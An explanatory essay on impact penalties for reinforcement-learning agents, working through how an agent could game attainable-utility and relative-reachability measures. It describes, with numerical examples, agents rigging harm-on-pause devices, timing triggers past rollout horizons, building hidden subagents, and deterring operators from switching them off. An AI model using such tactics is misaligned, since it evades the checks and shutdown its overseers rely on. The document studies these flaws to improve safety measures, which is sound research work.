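# How an agent can game the baseline and the scale of an impact penalty

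## How an impact penalty compares acting with doing nothing

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an artificial agent's reward, in proportion to how much the agent's action changes things compared with a baseline. The baseline is usually what would have happened had the agent done nothing. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards how to behave. The penalty is meant to limit the harm an agent does when its designers have left something important out of the reward. But the agent's own behaviour can change some of the numbers used to calculate the penalty, so the agent may reduce its penalty while changing the world just as much.

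*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) considers an agent that has to carry a box across a room with vases in it. The reward depends only on the box arriving, so if the shortest path runs through a vase, an agent that maximizes this reward walks through the vase. The designers could add a rule about vases, but they would also need a rule for everything else the agent might damage, and they would have to think of each one in advance. A flat ban on irreversible changes would be too strict, because an agent that has to make an omelette must break eggs. With an impact penalty, the agent can still break the eggs if the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty, but saving a few steps is not worth the penalty for breaking a vase.

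Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) give a further reason in *Conservative Agency*. Designers can correct a bad reward once they notice it, but that is too late if a factory robot has already wrecked an expensive machine that it would need to use under the corrected reward.

### Attainable value

The formal setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent acting step by step. At each step the world is in a state s (where the robot stands, where the box is, which vases are intact). The agent picks an action a and receives a reward R(s,a), and the world moves to a new state. One available action is the no-op, written ∅, which counts as doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues define it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

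Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so a reward of 1 is worth γ if it is one step away and γ² if it is two steps away. A goal that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever is therefore worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

The attainable value Q(s,a) is the maximum total discounted reward the agent could still collect for a given goal after taking action a in state s. The agent need not be pursuing that goal. For example, we can calculate how well a box-carrying robot could water the plants from its current position, even if nobody ever asks it to water anything. The calculation assumes that the agent pursues the goal as well as possible from the next step onward. Q(s,∅) is therefore the value of doing nothing for one step and then pursuing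 the goal as well as possible, not the value of doing nothing forever.

The central proposal in this literature is to measure impact by changes in these values. Alexander Turner first set out this method, which he called attainable utility preservation (AUP), in the 2018 post *Towards a New Impact Measure*. The guiding intuition is that an agent that makes one paperclip can still do nearly everything it could do before, whereas an agent that turns the planet into paperclips cannot.

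### The AUP formula

In the 2019 version, the designers choose a set of auxiliary goals, which the agent has no instruction to pursue and which serve only to measure changes in its abilities. With Qᵢ for the attainable value of the i-th auxiliary goal, the agent's reward becomes

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

R(s,a) is the ordinary reward for the task. The numerator is the raw penalty, which compares, for each goal, what the agent could achieve after the action with what it could achieve after pausing. The denominator is the scale. λ (zero or larger) sets the penalty's weight relative to the task reward, and Turner and colleagues suggest loosely interpreting it as the designers' belief about how wrong the task reward might be.

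The auxiliary goals can be unrelated to what the designers want, and Turner and colleagues drew theirs at random. They argue that large disruptions interfere with many goals. Spilled paint interferes with every objective that needs a clean floor, so a penalty for interfering with any of them tends to protect the correct one too.

The vertical bars mean that the agent is penalized for gains in ability as much as for losses. Gains are included because they can come from avoiding correction, even though nobody minds an agent getting better at the right task. Suppose that doing nothing would lead to the agent's shutdown. If the agent hides somewhere in the factory instead, it keeps its ability to pursue all sorts of goals, so its attainable values are higher than under the no-op. A penalty on losses alone would not count this increase.

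In an invented example, γ is 0.9, λ is 1, and the only auxiliary goal pays 0.1 per step for each vase still standing. The room holds ten vases. If the robot idles, it can collect 1 per step forever, so Q(s,∅) = 10. If it pushes past the shelf and knocks down eight vases, it can collect only 0.2 per step from then on, so Q(s,a) = 2. The penalty is |2 − 10| / 10 = 0.8.

Suppose that barging through delivers the box at once, for a task reward of 1, while walking round delivers it two steps later and breaks nothing. The shortcut earns 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The detour earns a reward discounted to 0.81, with no penalty, so the agent takes the detour. If there were no detour, the agent would still barge through, since 0.2 is more than the zero it gets for idling. Raising λ to 2 would lower the shortcut's value to 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so an agent with no detour would stay where it is.

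### Why divide at all

Without the division, the raw penalty in the example would be 8, a number that depends on choices unrelated to vases. The size of an auxiliary reward is arbitrary, and multiplying it by 100 changes the values for the same accident to 1,000 and 200 and the raw penalty to 800, though the best way of pursuing the goal stays the same. Thirty copies of the vase goal give a raw penalty of 240. With γ at 0.99, the agent looks further ahead, so the two values become 100 and 20 and the raw penalty is 80. The ratio is still 0.8 in all of these cases. The division turns the penalty into something like a fraction of the agent's total ability, so a given λ means roughly the same thing in different settings.

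The fraction reaches 1 when an action wipes out everything the agent could have achieved on the auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues note that in their test worlds, reaching the target ends the episode and brings every auxiliary value to zero, so finishing the task earns exactly 1 − λ and an agent with λ above 1 never finishes. The fraction has no upper limit for gains. An action that raised the attainable value from 10 to 30 would make it 20/10 = 2.

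The normalization corrects for multiplying an auxiliary reward by a positive constant, but not for adding a constant to it. Neither change affects the best behaviour, but an added constant cancels in the numerator and remains in the divisor. If the vase goal gives an extra reward of 1 per step whatever happens, the two values become 20 and 12, and the penalty for the same eight vases falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Turner and colleagues prove full invariance only when the divisor is itself a difference of this kind, such as the raw penalty of some mild action, which they offer as an alternative scale.

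Other designs don't use a scale that depends on the state. When Krakovna and colleagues compare AUP's measure with their own, they average over the number of goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the penalty to agents built on language models and drops the divisor. It replaces attainable values with scores that a group of overseers, such as smaller models, give to each candidate action, and it sums the differences from the scores of a cautious default action. The procedure needs no separate scale because it adjusts λ during use, raising it after a bad outcome and lowering it after a safe one.

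### Three baselines

"Compared with doing nothing" can mean several things, and each meaning puts a different quantity in the place of Q(s,∅).

The starting-state baseline compares the current world with the world as it was when the agent began. This penalizes the agent even for changes it did not cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands, and so gives it an incentive to stop outside processes. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, the agent takes a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it.

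The fixed inaction baseline compares the present with what would have followed if the agent had done nothing from the start. The movement of the clock's hands no longer adds to the penalty, since they would have moved anyway. But the penalty continues for as long as the agent's effects last, which can give the agent an incentive to undo good work. This behaviour is known as offsetting. For example, an agent that earns a reward for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

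The stepwise inaction baseline, which AUP uses, is what would happen if the agent did nothing at the current step, given everything it has already done. Turner and colleagues favor it because the agent is penalized for each effect only once, when it acts, and because the penalty for doing nothing is always zero, since the formula then subtracts Q(s,∅) from itself. They add that the baseline allows other agents, such as people, to respond to what the agent does. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline for much the same reasons.

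A drawback of the stepwise baseline is that the agent's past actions affect the reference point. Once the robot has broken a vase or built a machine, the next comparison starts from a world that contains the broken vase or the machine. The fixed inaction baseline does not shift in this way, because nothing the agent does can change what would have happened if it had done nothing.

The no-op can be unsafe even when its penalty is zero. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, repeat the standard counterexample of a self-driving car that enters a curve and crashes if it does nothing. The baseline is a point to measure from, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly distinguishes baselines in the side-effects literature from reference values for judging how well an agent performs.

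### Measured and real impact

The measured impact of an action is the number the formula returns. Its real impact is the difference it makes to the world, including to the things people care about. The two can differ even when the agent isn't trying to game the penalty. If the only auxiliary goal is about vases, smashing a window adds nothing to the penalty. Adding more goals reduces this mismatch but doesn't eliminate it.

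Timing opens another gap. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, with an auxiliary goal that pays 1 for every step it stays on. At γ = 0.9, disabling the switch now gives an attainable value of 10. Pausing gives 9, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The raw penalty is 1, although the real contrast is between staying on and being off, which is worth 10. (The usual repair is an inaction rollout, a simulated run of no-ops on both sides before the comparison.)

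An agent games the penalty when it acts in order to widen such a gap. Turner and colleagues want to avoid any incentive to "artificially reduce the measured penalty", and give the example of an agent that builds a car and then immediately takes it apart. The agent can exploit the formula in two places, because Q(s,∅) appears twice and depends on the state, which the agent's earlier actions helped to bring about.

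Q(s,∅) is both the term subtracted in the penalty's numerator and the divisor, so the robot can game it in two ways. It can shrink the difference by arranging for pausing to bring down eight vases too. Q(s,∅) is then 2, the same as Q(s,a), and the penalty for barging past the shelf is |2 − 2| / 2 = 0. Alternatively, it can increase the divisor by first taking charge of seventy more vases in other rooms. Idling then leaves an attainable value of 80 and barging through leaves 72, so the penalty is 8/80 = 0.1, not counting the penalties it incurred while acquiring the seventy. This second method needs both values to rise together. If only Q(s,∅) rose, say to 20, the difference would grow along with the divisor and the penalty would rise to 18/20 = 0.9.

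Eight vases lie broken on the floor in each case, at a price of 0.8, 0 or 0.1.

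## A device that does harm if the agent stops

A dead-man's switch on a train is a pedal or handle that applies the brakes if the driver lets go. An agent under an impact penalty could build a harmful version that does damage as soon as the agent stops acting. AUP measures each action against a pause, so if the device makes pausing destructive, a deliberately destructive action gets a low penalty.

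In the vase room, the robot is standing beside the shelf with its box. At the first step, it props a weight against the shelf and sets a trigger so that the weight will topple eight vases the first time the robot takes a no-op. At the second step, it barges past the shelf and breaks the same eight vases itself. The no-op and barging now both leave an attainable value of 2, so the penalty for barging falls from 0.8 to 0.

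With the device, the robot breaks vases it would otherwise have walked around. With λ at 1, barging through immediately was worth 0.2 and the harmless detour was worth 0.81. Arming the device first delays the delivery by one step, which reduces its value to 0.9, but neither step incurs a penalty. If arming took three steps, the delivery would be worth only 0.729 and the robot would take the detour. But in a room with no detour, the alternative is to idle for zero reward, so arming the device is better however long it takes. Raising λ doesn't help, because it multiplies a penalty of zero.

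The device has to match the planned damage closely. One that would topple seven vases leaves a baseline of 3 and a penalty of |2 − 3| / 3 = 0.33. One that would topple nine leaves a baseline of 1 and a penalty of |2 − 1| / 1 = 1, which is higher than the penalty with no device, because the absolute value penalizes an extra surviving vase as well as a lost one. With several auxiliary goals, the device has to match the damage for each goal. Suppose barging also scratches the floor, and a second goal is worth 10 with a clean floor and 4 with a scratched one. The penalty without a device is (8 + 6) / 20 = 0.7. A device that topples only the vases lowers it to (0 + 6) / (2 + 10) = 0.5. To reach zero, the device would have to scratch the floor too.

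Penalties that count only losses are easier to game. One example is Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability, which averages how much harder it has become to reach each possible state of the world. The robot can bring such a penalty to zero with any device at least as destructive as its plan, even if the device's effects don't closely match the plan's.

Once the device is live, AUP's absolute difference also penalizes any action that keeps all ten vases standing, including taking the detour and unhooking the weight. Such an action leaves a value of 10 against a baseline of 2, for a penalty of |10 − 2| / 2 = 4. So the robot has to barge at the very next step. If a person blocks its way, it can get a penalty of zero by idling and letting the weight fall. The robot is in the same position as the self-driving car that crashes in a curve if it does nothing, except that the robot created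 the danger itself.

### Why arming costs so little

The formula compares arming the device with a no-op in the original room, after which the value is 10. The value after arming is the most vase reward the robot could still collect. A robot that cared only about vases would keep all ten standing, either by never taking a no-op or by removing the weight at the next step. The value is therefore still 10, and the penalty for arming is |10 − 10| / 10 = 0.

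The two steps of the trick therefore rest on different assumptions about the device. The formula uses the best possible future when the robot arms the device, and in that future it never goes off. But when the robot barges, the formula uses Q(s,∅), which begins with a no-op that sets the device off at once.

Adding more auxiliary goals raises the penalty for arming less than one might expect, because each goal is valued as if the robot would pursue only that goal. A goal that gives a reward of 1 for each step spent watering plants is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 after either a pause or arming, since a robot pursuing only that goal would let the vases fall. Here, arming lowers the value only of a goal that requires both watering and standing vases. Suppose the robot must keep a hand on a cord to hold the weight back, and a goal gives a reward of 1 for each step of watering while all ten vases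 stand. The robot would first have to spend a step unhooking the weight, which lowers the value of this goal from 9 to 8.1. With the original vase goal included, the penalty for arming is (0 + 0.9) / (10 + 9), or about 0.05. A real device would also use up parts and time, which could affect other goals, but these effects depend on what the device is made of and have little to do with how much it would destroy.

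The post *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* argues that the stepwise inaction baseline produces time-inconsistent agents, meaning agents that would give up some reward now to restrict their own choices later. The dead-man's switch is an example. The robot loses 0.1 of reward by delivering one step late, but it removes harmless idling from its later options. Under an ordinary reward function, an agent acting alone never gains by losing an option. The post raises the concern that the environment can exploit a time-inconsistent agent by taking reward from it and giving nothing back.

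The robot's behaviour seems consistent if the description of the world includes whether the device is live. The penalty is then an ordinary reward that is higher in rigged rooms, so it makes sense for the robot to go to them. But the designers didn't want a reward that favours rigged rooms.

### Letting the simulation run on

The natural response is to check what would happen if the robot did nothing after arming the device. Krakovna and colleagues introduced a method for this to address a simpler problem. Suppose an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will carry it off the end. The vase is still intact just after the action, so the stepwise comparison produces no penalty. When the vase later breaks, it also breaks in the baseline, so the agent is never penalized.

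The proposed fix is an inaction rollout, which simulates a series of no-ops from the state after the action and another from the baseline state, then compares the two sequences. The vase falls off the belt in the first sequence and stays safe in the second.

To put this in a formula, write V(s) for the attainable value in state s before the agent chooses its next action, and s₀, s₁, s₂, … for the states the simulation passes through, starting from s₀ = s. The rollout value is

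$$RV(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,V(s_k)$$

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1, so RV is a weighted average of the attainable values along the rollout that gives earlier states more weight. The AUP version of the penalty for an action is the absolute difference between the rollout value after the action and the rollout value of the baseline, averaged over the auxiliary goals.

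In the rigged room, the first state of the rollout has a value of 10, because the robot could still hold the weight back. The first simulated no-op sets off the device, and every later state has a value of 2. The rollout value is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The baseline, in which the robot never armed anything, stays at 10. The difference is 7.2. Dividing it by 10, to match the scale of the earlier examples, gives a penalty of 0.72 for arming the device.

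A simpler version of the rollout waits for a while and compares the two sequences only once, at the end. This gives |2 − 10| / 10 = 0.8, the full penalty for barging. The weighted average is slightly lower because its first term covers a time when the room is still intact.

Barging from the rigged room still incurs no penalty, since both sequences then contain eight broken vases. But the robot already received a penalty when it armed the device. Arming and then barging is now worth 0.9 − 0.72 = 0.18 with the weighted average, or 0.1 with the single comparison. Both are worse than barging straight away for 0.2, and much worse than the detour, so the reply works against this device.

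Simulating at every step what would happen if the agent stopped acting also penalizes some innocent activities, such as driving a car or carrying a pan of boiling water, because stopping partway through them is often harmful. Turner ran into this problem in 2018 with a small grid world in which an agent had to cross a dog's path, and pausing in the wrong place would have hurt the dog. The agent held back until near the end of its plan, when the simulation was too short to register the danger and stepping into the path no longer incurred a penalty. It then reached its goal without harming the dog.

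### A device that goes live later

The same weakness lets a more patient robot use the dead-man's switch again. Krakovna and colleagues point out that Turner and colleagues compare the rollouts at a single later time, which is easy to compute but misses anything that happens after that time. Turner's 2018 version takes the larger of an immediate and a delayed comparison, so an effect that fades during the wait still counts. If idling set off the device only after the wait had ended, both comparisons would miss it.

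Suppose the penalty compares attainable values after 20 simulated no-ops. The robot adds a clock to its device, so that the trigger does nothing for the first 20 steps after arming and responds to a no-op from step 21 onward. If the robot arms the device at step 0, the simulation covers steps 1 to 20, and nothing falls. The attainable value at the end is still 10, because a robot whose goal was to protect the vases would remove the weight or keep moving from then on, so the penalty for arming is again zero.

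At step 1 the robot considers barging, and the simulation now reaches step 21. In the sequence that begins with a no-op, the clock has run out by then and the eight vases have fallen. The same eight vases are broken in the sequence that begins with barging, so the value is 2 in both. The penalty is therefore zero, and the robot collects the full 0.9. It doesn't have to wait for the device to go live, and can barge while the trigger is still 20 steps from breaking any vases. The simulation run at arming ends just before the device's effect, and the one run a step later includes that effect in both sequences.

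A longer simulation doesn't solve the problem, since the robot can set its clock to match. But the robot does need to know the simulation's length fairly precisely. With the clock set for step 50, it would incur the full penalty if it barged at step 1, and it would have to wait until step 30 to barge without a penalty.

The discounted sum that Krakovna and colleagues use has no last step, and it holds up much better. If the vases fall after n simulated no-ops, the rollout value after arming is 10 − 8γⁿ, and the penalty for arming is 0.8γⁿ. This is small when n is large. But a distant trigger also does little to lower the baseline when the robot later barges. If the robot idles after arming and barges at step m, no later than step n, the penalty at that step is 0.8(1 − γⁿ⁻ᵐ). Seen from step 0, this is worth 0.8(γᵐ − γⁿ). Adding the price of arming gives

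$$0.8\,\gamma^{n} + 0.8\,(\gamma^{m}-\gamma^{n}) = 0.8\,\gamma^{m}$$

which is what the robot would have paid for barging at step m in a room with no device. The clock setting drops out. The robot can move part of the charge from one step to another, but it can't reduce the total.

The following figures are for a robot that arms the device at step 0 and barges at step 1, with γ at 0.9, a fixed scale of 10, and all penalties discounted to step 0. Without any device, the penalty for barging at step 1 would be 0.72 under either method.

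| No-ops until the vases fall | Discounted sum: arming | Discounted sum: barging | Discounted sum: total | Single comparison after 20 no-ops: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 21 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.004 | 0.716 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The cancellation requires a fixed scale, whereas AUP's own scale falls when the device lowers the baseline. It also requires the simulation to use the same discount factor as the agent's reward, and the agent to have a world model good enough to predict what the device will do, however far in the future. Krakovna and colleagues compute the infinite sum recursively in small deterministic environments, but an agent in a complicated world would probably have to stop the simulation somewhere. A sum that stops after 20 no-ops loses only its tail, so with γ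 at 0.9 the robot could save at most about 0.09 by setting the device to act after that point.

A more basic problem is that the sum gives distant harm very little weight. If the device would break eight vases after 50 idle steps, the penalty for leaving it behind is 0.004. The robot can't use this to lower the penalty for getting its box past the shelf relative to its reward, because the reward for a delivery at step 50 shrinks at the same rate. But if another rewarding plan creates such a hazard as a by-product, the robot incurs almost no penalty for it. The owner of the vases presumably minds a breakage at step 50 about as much as one at step 1. Raising γ to 0.99 would increase the penalty to about 0.48, but it would require reliable predictions over a much longer period.

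Turner anticipated this strategy in 2018 and called it "impact shunting", which means delaying an impact until after the end of the period over which the agent plans. He also noted that the penalty covers less and less of the future as the end of that period approaches. Late enough in the period, even a short delay would hide the device from the penalty. He proposed intent verification, a rule that heavily penalizes any action that does not serve the task better than doing nothing, which would presumably include rigging a shelf. A fixed inaction baseline would keep the device out of the comparison.

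### Switching the robot off

Krakovna and colleagues say that a no-op amounts to switching the agent off for a step. If so, a device that responds to a no-op also responds to the off-switch. An operator who sees the robot rigging the shelf and cuts the robot's power will make the eight vases fall.

This can happen even if the robot has no interest in protecting itself. It armed the device to lower its penalty, and the threat to the operator is a by-product. If the shelf held something more valuable than vases, the operator might well leave the robot running. So a penalty meant to limit damage from a badly specified reward can give the agent a reason to build something that makes the reward harder to correct.

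Turner asked in 2018 that an impact measure penalize any plan that would have a high impact if someone disabled the agent partway through. He gave two reasons. People may want to shut the agent down, which is difficult if its plans are harmless only when it completes them. And a plan of that kind is more likely to go wrong if a single step fails. His illustration was juggling bombs, which has a low impact only as long as the juggler is good at it. (Turner later stopped endorsing the wider checklist to which this requirement belonged, but the two reasons don't depend on the rest of it.)

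Without rollouts, the AUP formula fails this requirement in the vase room, because arming the device adds no penalty. Turner argued that AUP with rollouts should satisfy it, because standing by and being off affect the outside world in much the same way, and the long-term penalty compares worlds in which the agent acts and then does nothing for a long time. The rollout is in effect a simulated shutdown after every action. This argument works well for the simple device, which the first simulated no-op sets off.

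It is weaker for the device with a clock, because a shutdown can last indefinitely and the simulation lasts only 20 steps. If an operator switches the robot off just after it arms the device, nothing will happen for 20 steps, and then the vases will fall. The penalty for arming was zero, so the measure gave the robot no reason to avoid a plan that was unsafe to interrupt. The discounted sum does penalize the delayed device, but only by 0.09 in this case, so a robot would accept the penalty for a plan worth more than that.

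If the designers instead define the no-op as standing still with the power on, the robot could build a device that does harm when a signal from the robot's power supply stops. No simulated no-op would set this device off, however long the simulation ran, but cutting the power would. The robot has no reason to build it for the baseline trick, because pausing would still leave ten vases standing and the penalty for barging would be no lower. But a robot that expects to be switched off might build it to deter the operator. If the robot's simulation includes the expected shutdown, AUP penalizes the device, because deterring the operator lets the robot keep abilities it would otherwise have lost. If the robot doesn't foresee the shutdown when it builds the device, there is no such gain to penalize.

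Once a device that responds to no-ops is active, the penalty also discourages the robot from making the room safe. Unhooking the weight raises the rollout value from 2 to 10, as large a change as breaking eight vases, so the robot receives a penalty of 0.8 on a fixed scale or 4 on AUP's own scale. It would therefore be better for the operator to unhook the weight by hand before touching the off-switch.

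## A helper that makes acting and pausing look the same

The robot with the dead-man's switch breaks the vases itself, but a second agent could do the damage instead, without anyone having to set a trap. *Low impact*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, describes two AI systems that would normally split a task. If one fails to act, the other does the whole task. Each system can then reason that almost the same things would happen if it did nothing, so it measures its own impact as close to zero, however much the two change together. The article credits Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, with first noticing this problem.

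Suppose two robots in the vase room are told to move the box past the shelf, and the second takes over immediately if the first pauses. If the first robot barges through, eight vases break and its attainable value is 2. If it pauses, the second robot breaks the same eight vases, so the value is again 2 and the penalty is |2 − 2| / 2 = 0. The second robot's penalty is also 0 if the first is its backup. As in the room with the armed device, the harmless detour would now give the first robot a penalty of 4. The designers may have added the second robot only to make deliveries more reliable.

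An agent could also build the backup itself. In the article's two-round version, it does so in the first round, which adds no impact because the two agents carry out the same steps that one would have carried out alone. In the second round, each agent has a backup, and both regard themselves as having hardly any impact. The designers could make the agent consider, in the first round, how the backup will affect the second. But an agent that plans its impact across rounds also has a reason to build a weather-control system in the first round, so that its later actions disturb the weather less, or to influence its programmers to give it lower-impact tasks.

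### A subagent in a grid world

Armstrong gives a more detailed argument in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. His agent moves on a grid, one square per turn, and can handle objects in the eight squares around it. Three parts lie to its west, and it can assemble them into a subagent, a second robot with the same abilities. The agent receives a task reward of 1 the first time any robot steps onto a blue button in the east.

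The only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps onto a red button, which is eight moves from the agent. The attainable value for that goal is therefore γ⁸, or about 0.43 when γ is 0.9. The red button represents a source of power. Armstrong suggests imagining that a robot has a small chance of getting out into the real world if it spends too long near the button.

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, a step toward the red button raises the attainable value from 0.43 to 0.48, which AUP's formula converts to a penalty of about 0.11. A turn spent assembling the subagent has no penalty, because the agent is still eight moves from the button, as it would be after a pause. The agent then programs the subagent to do nothing for its first two turns and whatever the agent chooses after that. Finally, it activates the subagent by attaching its legs. This also has no penalty,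 because the two idle turns prevent the subagent from interfering if the agent heads for the red button, so the attainable value is still γ⁸.

From then on, the agent takes only no-ops. The state after its action is therefore the same as the state after a no-op, so any measure of the difference between them is zero. The subagent can walk to the blue button, or take over the grid, and the agent collects the reward. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong points out that this defeats every impact measure that uses the stepwise baseline, however it measures distance between states. The only remaining constraint on the subagent is that the agent must always be able to take the no-op.

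Unlike the dead-man's switch, the subagent doesn't have to match any planned damage. But the agent needs a task reward that depends on the result rather than on who produces it. If the agent had to stand on the blue button itself, the subagent could perhaps carry it there.

### Holding the attainable value constant

In the grid world, two idle turns are enough to hide the subagent. With other auxiliary goals, the subagent could make the goal easier to reach by helping or harder by competing, and either change would produce a penalty when the agent builds the subagent.

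Armstrong's general solution exploits the formula's assumption that the agent will pursue the auxiliary goal as well as it can. The agent programs the subagent so that, if the agent ever starts to pursue an auxiliary goal, the subagent helps or hinders it just enough to keep the attainable value where it would have been without a subagent. Otherwise, the subagent can act freely. The agent never does pursue an auxiliary goal, so the subagent never has to help or hinder it.

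In the vase room, the robot could build a helper that stands still while the robot guards the vases and pushes past the shelf when the robot pauses. The vase goal is still worth 10 after this, because a robot pursuing that goal would keep guarding the vases. The robot then pauses, and the helper delivers the box and breaks eight vases. The robot's penalty is zero both when it builds the helper and when it pauses.

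Adding auxiliary goals makes the subagent more complicated to program, but it doesn't have to balance all the goals at once. Each goal's value is calculated separately, so the subagent can respond to whichever goal its maker seems to be pursuing. If the subagent can be anything from very helpful to very obstructive, some setting in between will probably leave that goal's value unchanged.

A reader of Armstrong's post objected that the definition is circular, because the subagent's behavior depends on which of its maker's actions would best serve the goal, which in turn depends on the subagent's behavior. Armstrong replied that the subagent only needs to follow a fixed rule, such as getting out of the way if its maker starts to move, and that the maker can calculate the best route to the red button given that rule. This seems right for a simple grid, but for a large set of goals in a complicated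 world, someone would still have to find the rule.

### Finishing on time or one turn late

Hiding the subagent is harder if the auxiliary goal is the task itself, as in a formula Turner proposed in 2020. A helper that is good at the task then raises the attainable value directly, and the gain comes sooner with each turn the agent spends building instead of pausing. A commenter named Ofer first suggested that the agent might be able to hide even this, and Armstrong described how.

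The agent programs the subagent to behave differently depending on when the subagent is finished. If the agent finishes it on time, the subagent restrains the agent for one turn, during which neither gets anything done, and then works on the task. If the agent finishes it one turn late, the subagent skips the restraint and starts work immediately.

Suppose building the helper takes three more turns, and once it starts it will earn a reward of 1 per step forever, which is worth 10 at that moment. If the agent keeps building, the helper is ready after three turns, wastes one and starts after four, which is worth 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56. If the agent pauses for a turn first, the helper is ready after four turns and starts at once, which is also worth 6.56. The two values are equal, so the penalty is zero. The same holds at every later turn of construction, because pausing delays completion by one turn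 but removes the turn the helper would have wasted.

With an ordinary helper, the two values would be 7.29 and 6.56, so each turn of building would have a penalty of (7.29 − 6.56) / 6.56, or about 0.11.

The agent loses one turn of the helper's work by using the trick. In this example, with λ at 1, that turn is worth 0.73, and the three penalties the trick avoids add up to only 0.30 after discounting. The agent would do better to build an ordinary helper and accept the penalties. If the helper took twenty turns to build, the lost turn would be worth 0.12 and the penalties would add up to 0.98, so the agent would do much better to use the trick. The trick therefore suits large projects better than small ones, which is a problem if the designers mainly want the penalty to prevent large ones.

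### Charging for the helper in advance

Victoria Krakovna, first author of the relative reachability paper, replied to Armstrong in the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. She didn't think it was useful to study the stepwise baseline without inaction rollouts, because that version fails to penalize any delayed effect, with or without subagents. With rollouts, the penalty for building a subagent includes whatever the subagent would do while its maker does nothing. The helper in the vase room would break eight vases after the first simulated no-op, so building it would incur the same penalty of 0.72 as arming the simplest dead-man's switch.

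Armstrong gave an example that rollouts miss. In one of his earlier grid worlds, a robot that steps on certain squares gains the power to teleport, which it needs to reach the red button. The agent builds a subagent that gains this power and uses it only to reach the blue button. Krakovna said the rollout shows no change because the auxiliary goal gives a reward only if the agent itself presses the red button, and because the subagent never goes to that button. If any robot could earn the reward and the subagent pressed the red button, the simulation would include this and the agent would incur a penalty.

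She concluded that a subagent lets an agent avoid the penalty only if the subagent achieves none of the auxiliary goals, and that designers can choose goals that make this difficult. For example, one goal could reward reaching any state other than the one just before the agent builds the subagent. If the agent idles instead, the world stays in that state. An active subagent changes the world at least once, which would trigger the penalty.

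Armstrong thought this would require a general way of identifying subagents, which he suspects is impossible. Krakovna answered that the designers would only have to recognize the starting state. But her example seems to work only if nothing changes while the agent is idle. In a world with people and weather, idling also leads to a different state, so both simulations would earn the reward and the difference between them would disappear. Krakovna required that doing nothing must not achieve the goal, and it may be hard to find goals that meet this condition and also respond to any subagent an agent might build.

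Armstrong's other objection was that a penalty for building the subagent will prevent it only if that penalty is larger than the one for doing the task some other way. Once the subagent exists, its maker incurs no more penalties, and an intelligent subagent can control its effects on the auxiliary goals much more precisely than most ordinary actions allow. Building one might therefore be the lowest-penalty way to do anything useful.

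Krakovna agreed that the comparison matters. She also accepted a point Armstrong had made elsewhere in the discussion, that building a subagent under rollouts amounts to switching from the stepwise baseline to a fixed inaction baseline from then on. When the maker builds the subagent, the rollout compares two futures in which the maker idles, one where the subagent acts and one where no subagent exists. The maker never acts again, so it never resets this comparison.

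The switch can be worth having. Krakovna's example is a winding road, where rollouts penalize a driver at every turn of the wheel. Suppose there are ten bends, and the penalty for not crashing at each is 0.5. An agent that drives the car itself incurs a total penalty of 5, ignoring discounting. If it builds a chauffeur, its own idling no longer crashes the car, so it is penalized only once, for the difference between making the trip and staying home. Krakovna regards this as a general flaw in inaction rollouts that designers need to fix.

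Armstrong also looked for a way to escape the rollouts. If the simulation assumed that the maker did something other than idle, the subagent could behave well whenever the maker did that and act freely otherwise. The maker would then idle in reality, leaving the subagent free. This fails with inaction rollouts, because the maker idles both in the simulation and in reality, so the subagent can't tell which one it is in. Armstrong at first had the maker release the subagent with a harmless signal, such as spinning on the spot. He corrected the post after a reader pointed out that the spin itself would be penalized, because the subagent acts freely in the simulation that follows a spin but stays restrained in the one that follows a pause.

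### Penalties that refer to a particular agent

How much a subagent can do under a fixed inaction baseline depends on whether the penalty is indexical, meaning that its definition refers to this particular agent. AUP and relative reachability are both indexical, because AUP measures what *the agent* could achieve and relative reachability depends on which states *the agent* could reach.

Armstrong's earlier proposal, "twenty billion questions", is non-indexical. It penalizes changes in the expected values of a very large number of facts about the world, compared with the baseline. With a fixed inaction baseline, a subagent doesn't help the agent avoid the penalty, because the penalty is the same whichever of them changes those facts.

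In the grid world, the fixed baseline for AUP is γ⁸ forever, because nothing happens if the agent never acts. If only gains above this value are penalized, the agent has to stay at least eight squares from the red button to avoid the penalty. The direct corridor to the blue button runs past the red one, so the agent takes a winding route of 28 turns, for a reward of γ²⁸, about 0.05. A subagent can walk the direct corridor in 9 turns, for a reward of γ⁹, about 0.39. Building the subagent is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19 turns.

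When the subagent passes the red button, it could step onto the button in one move, so its own attainable value would be γ, or 0.9. But the penalty uses the maker's attainable value, which is only 0.43 because the maker is still at the starting point, eight moves away.

This works only if the maker can't control the subagent. If the subagent would obey a shout of "go south!", the maker could best pursue the red-button goal by shouting, and its own attainable value would rise to 0.9. The maker therefore has to give up some control to escape the penalty.

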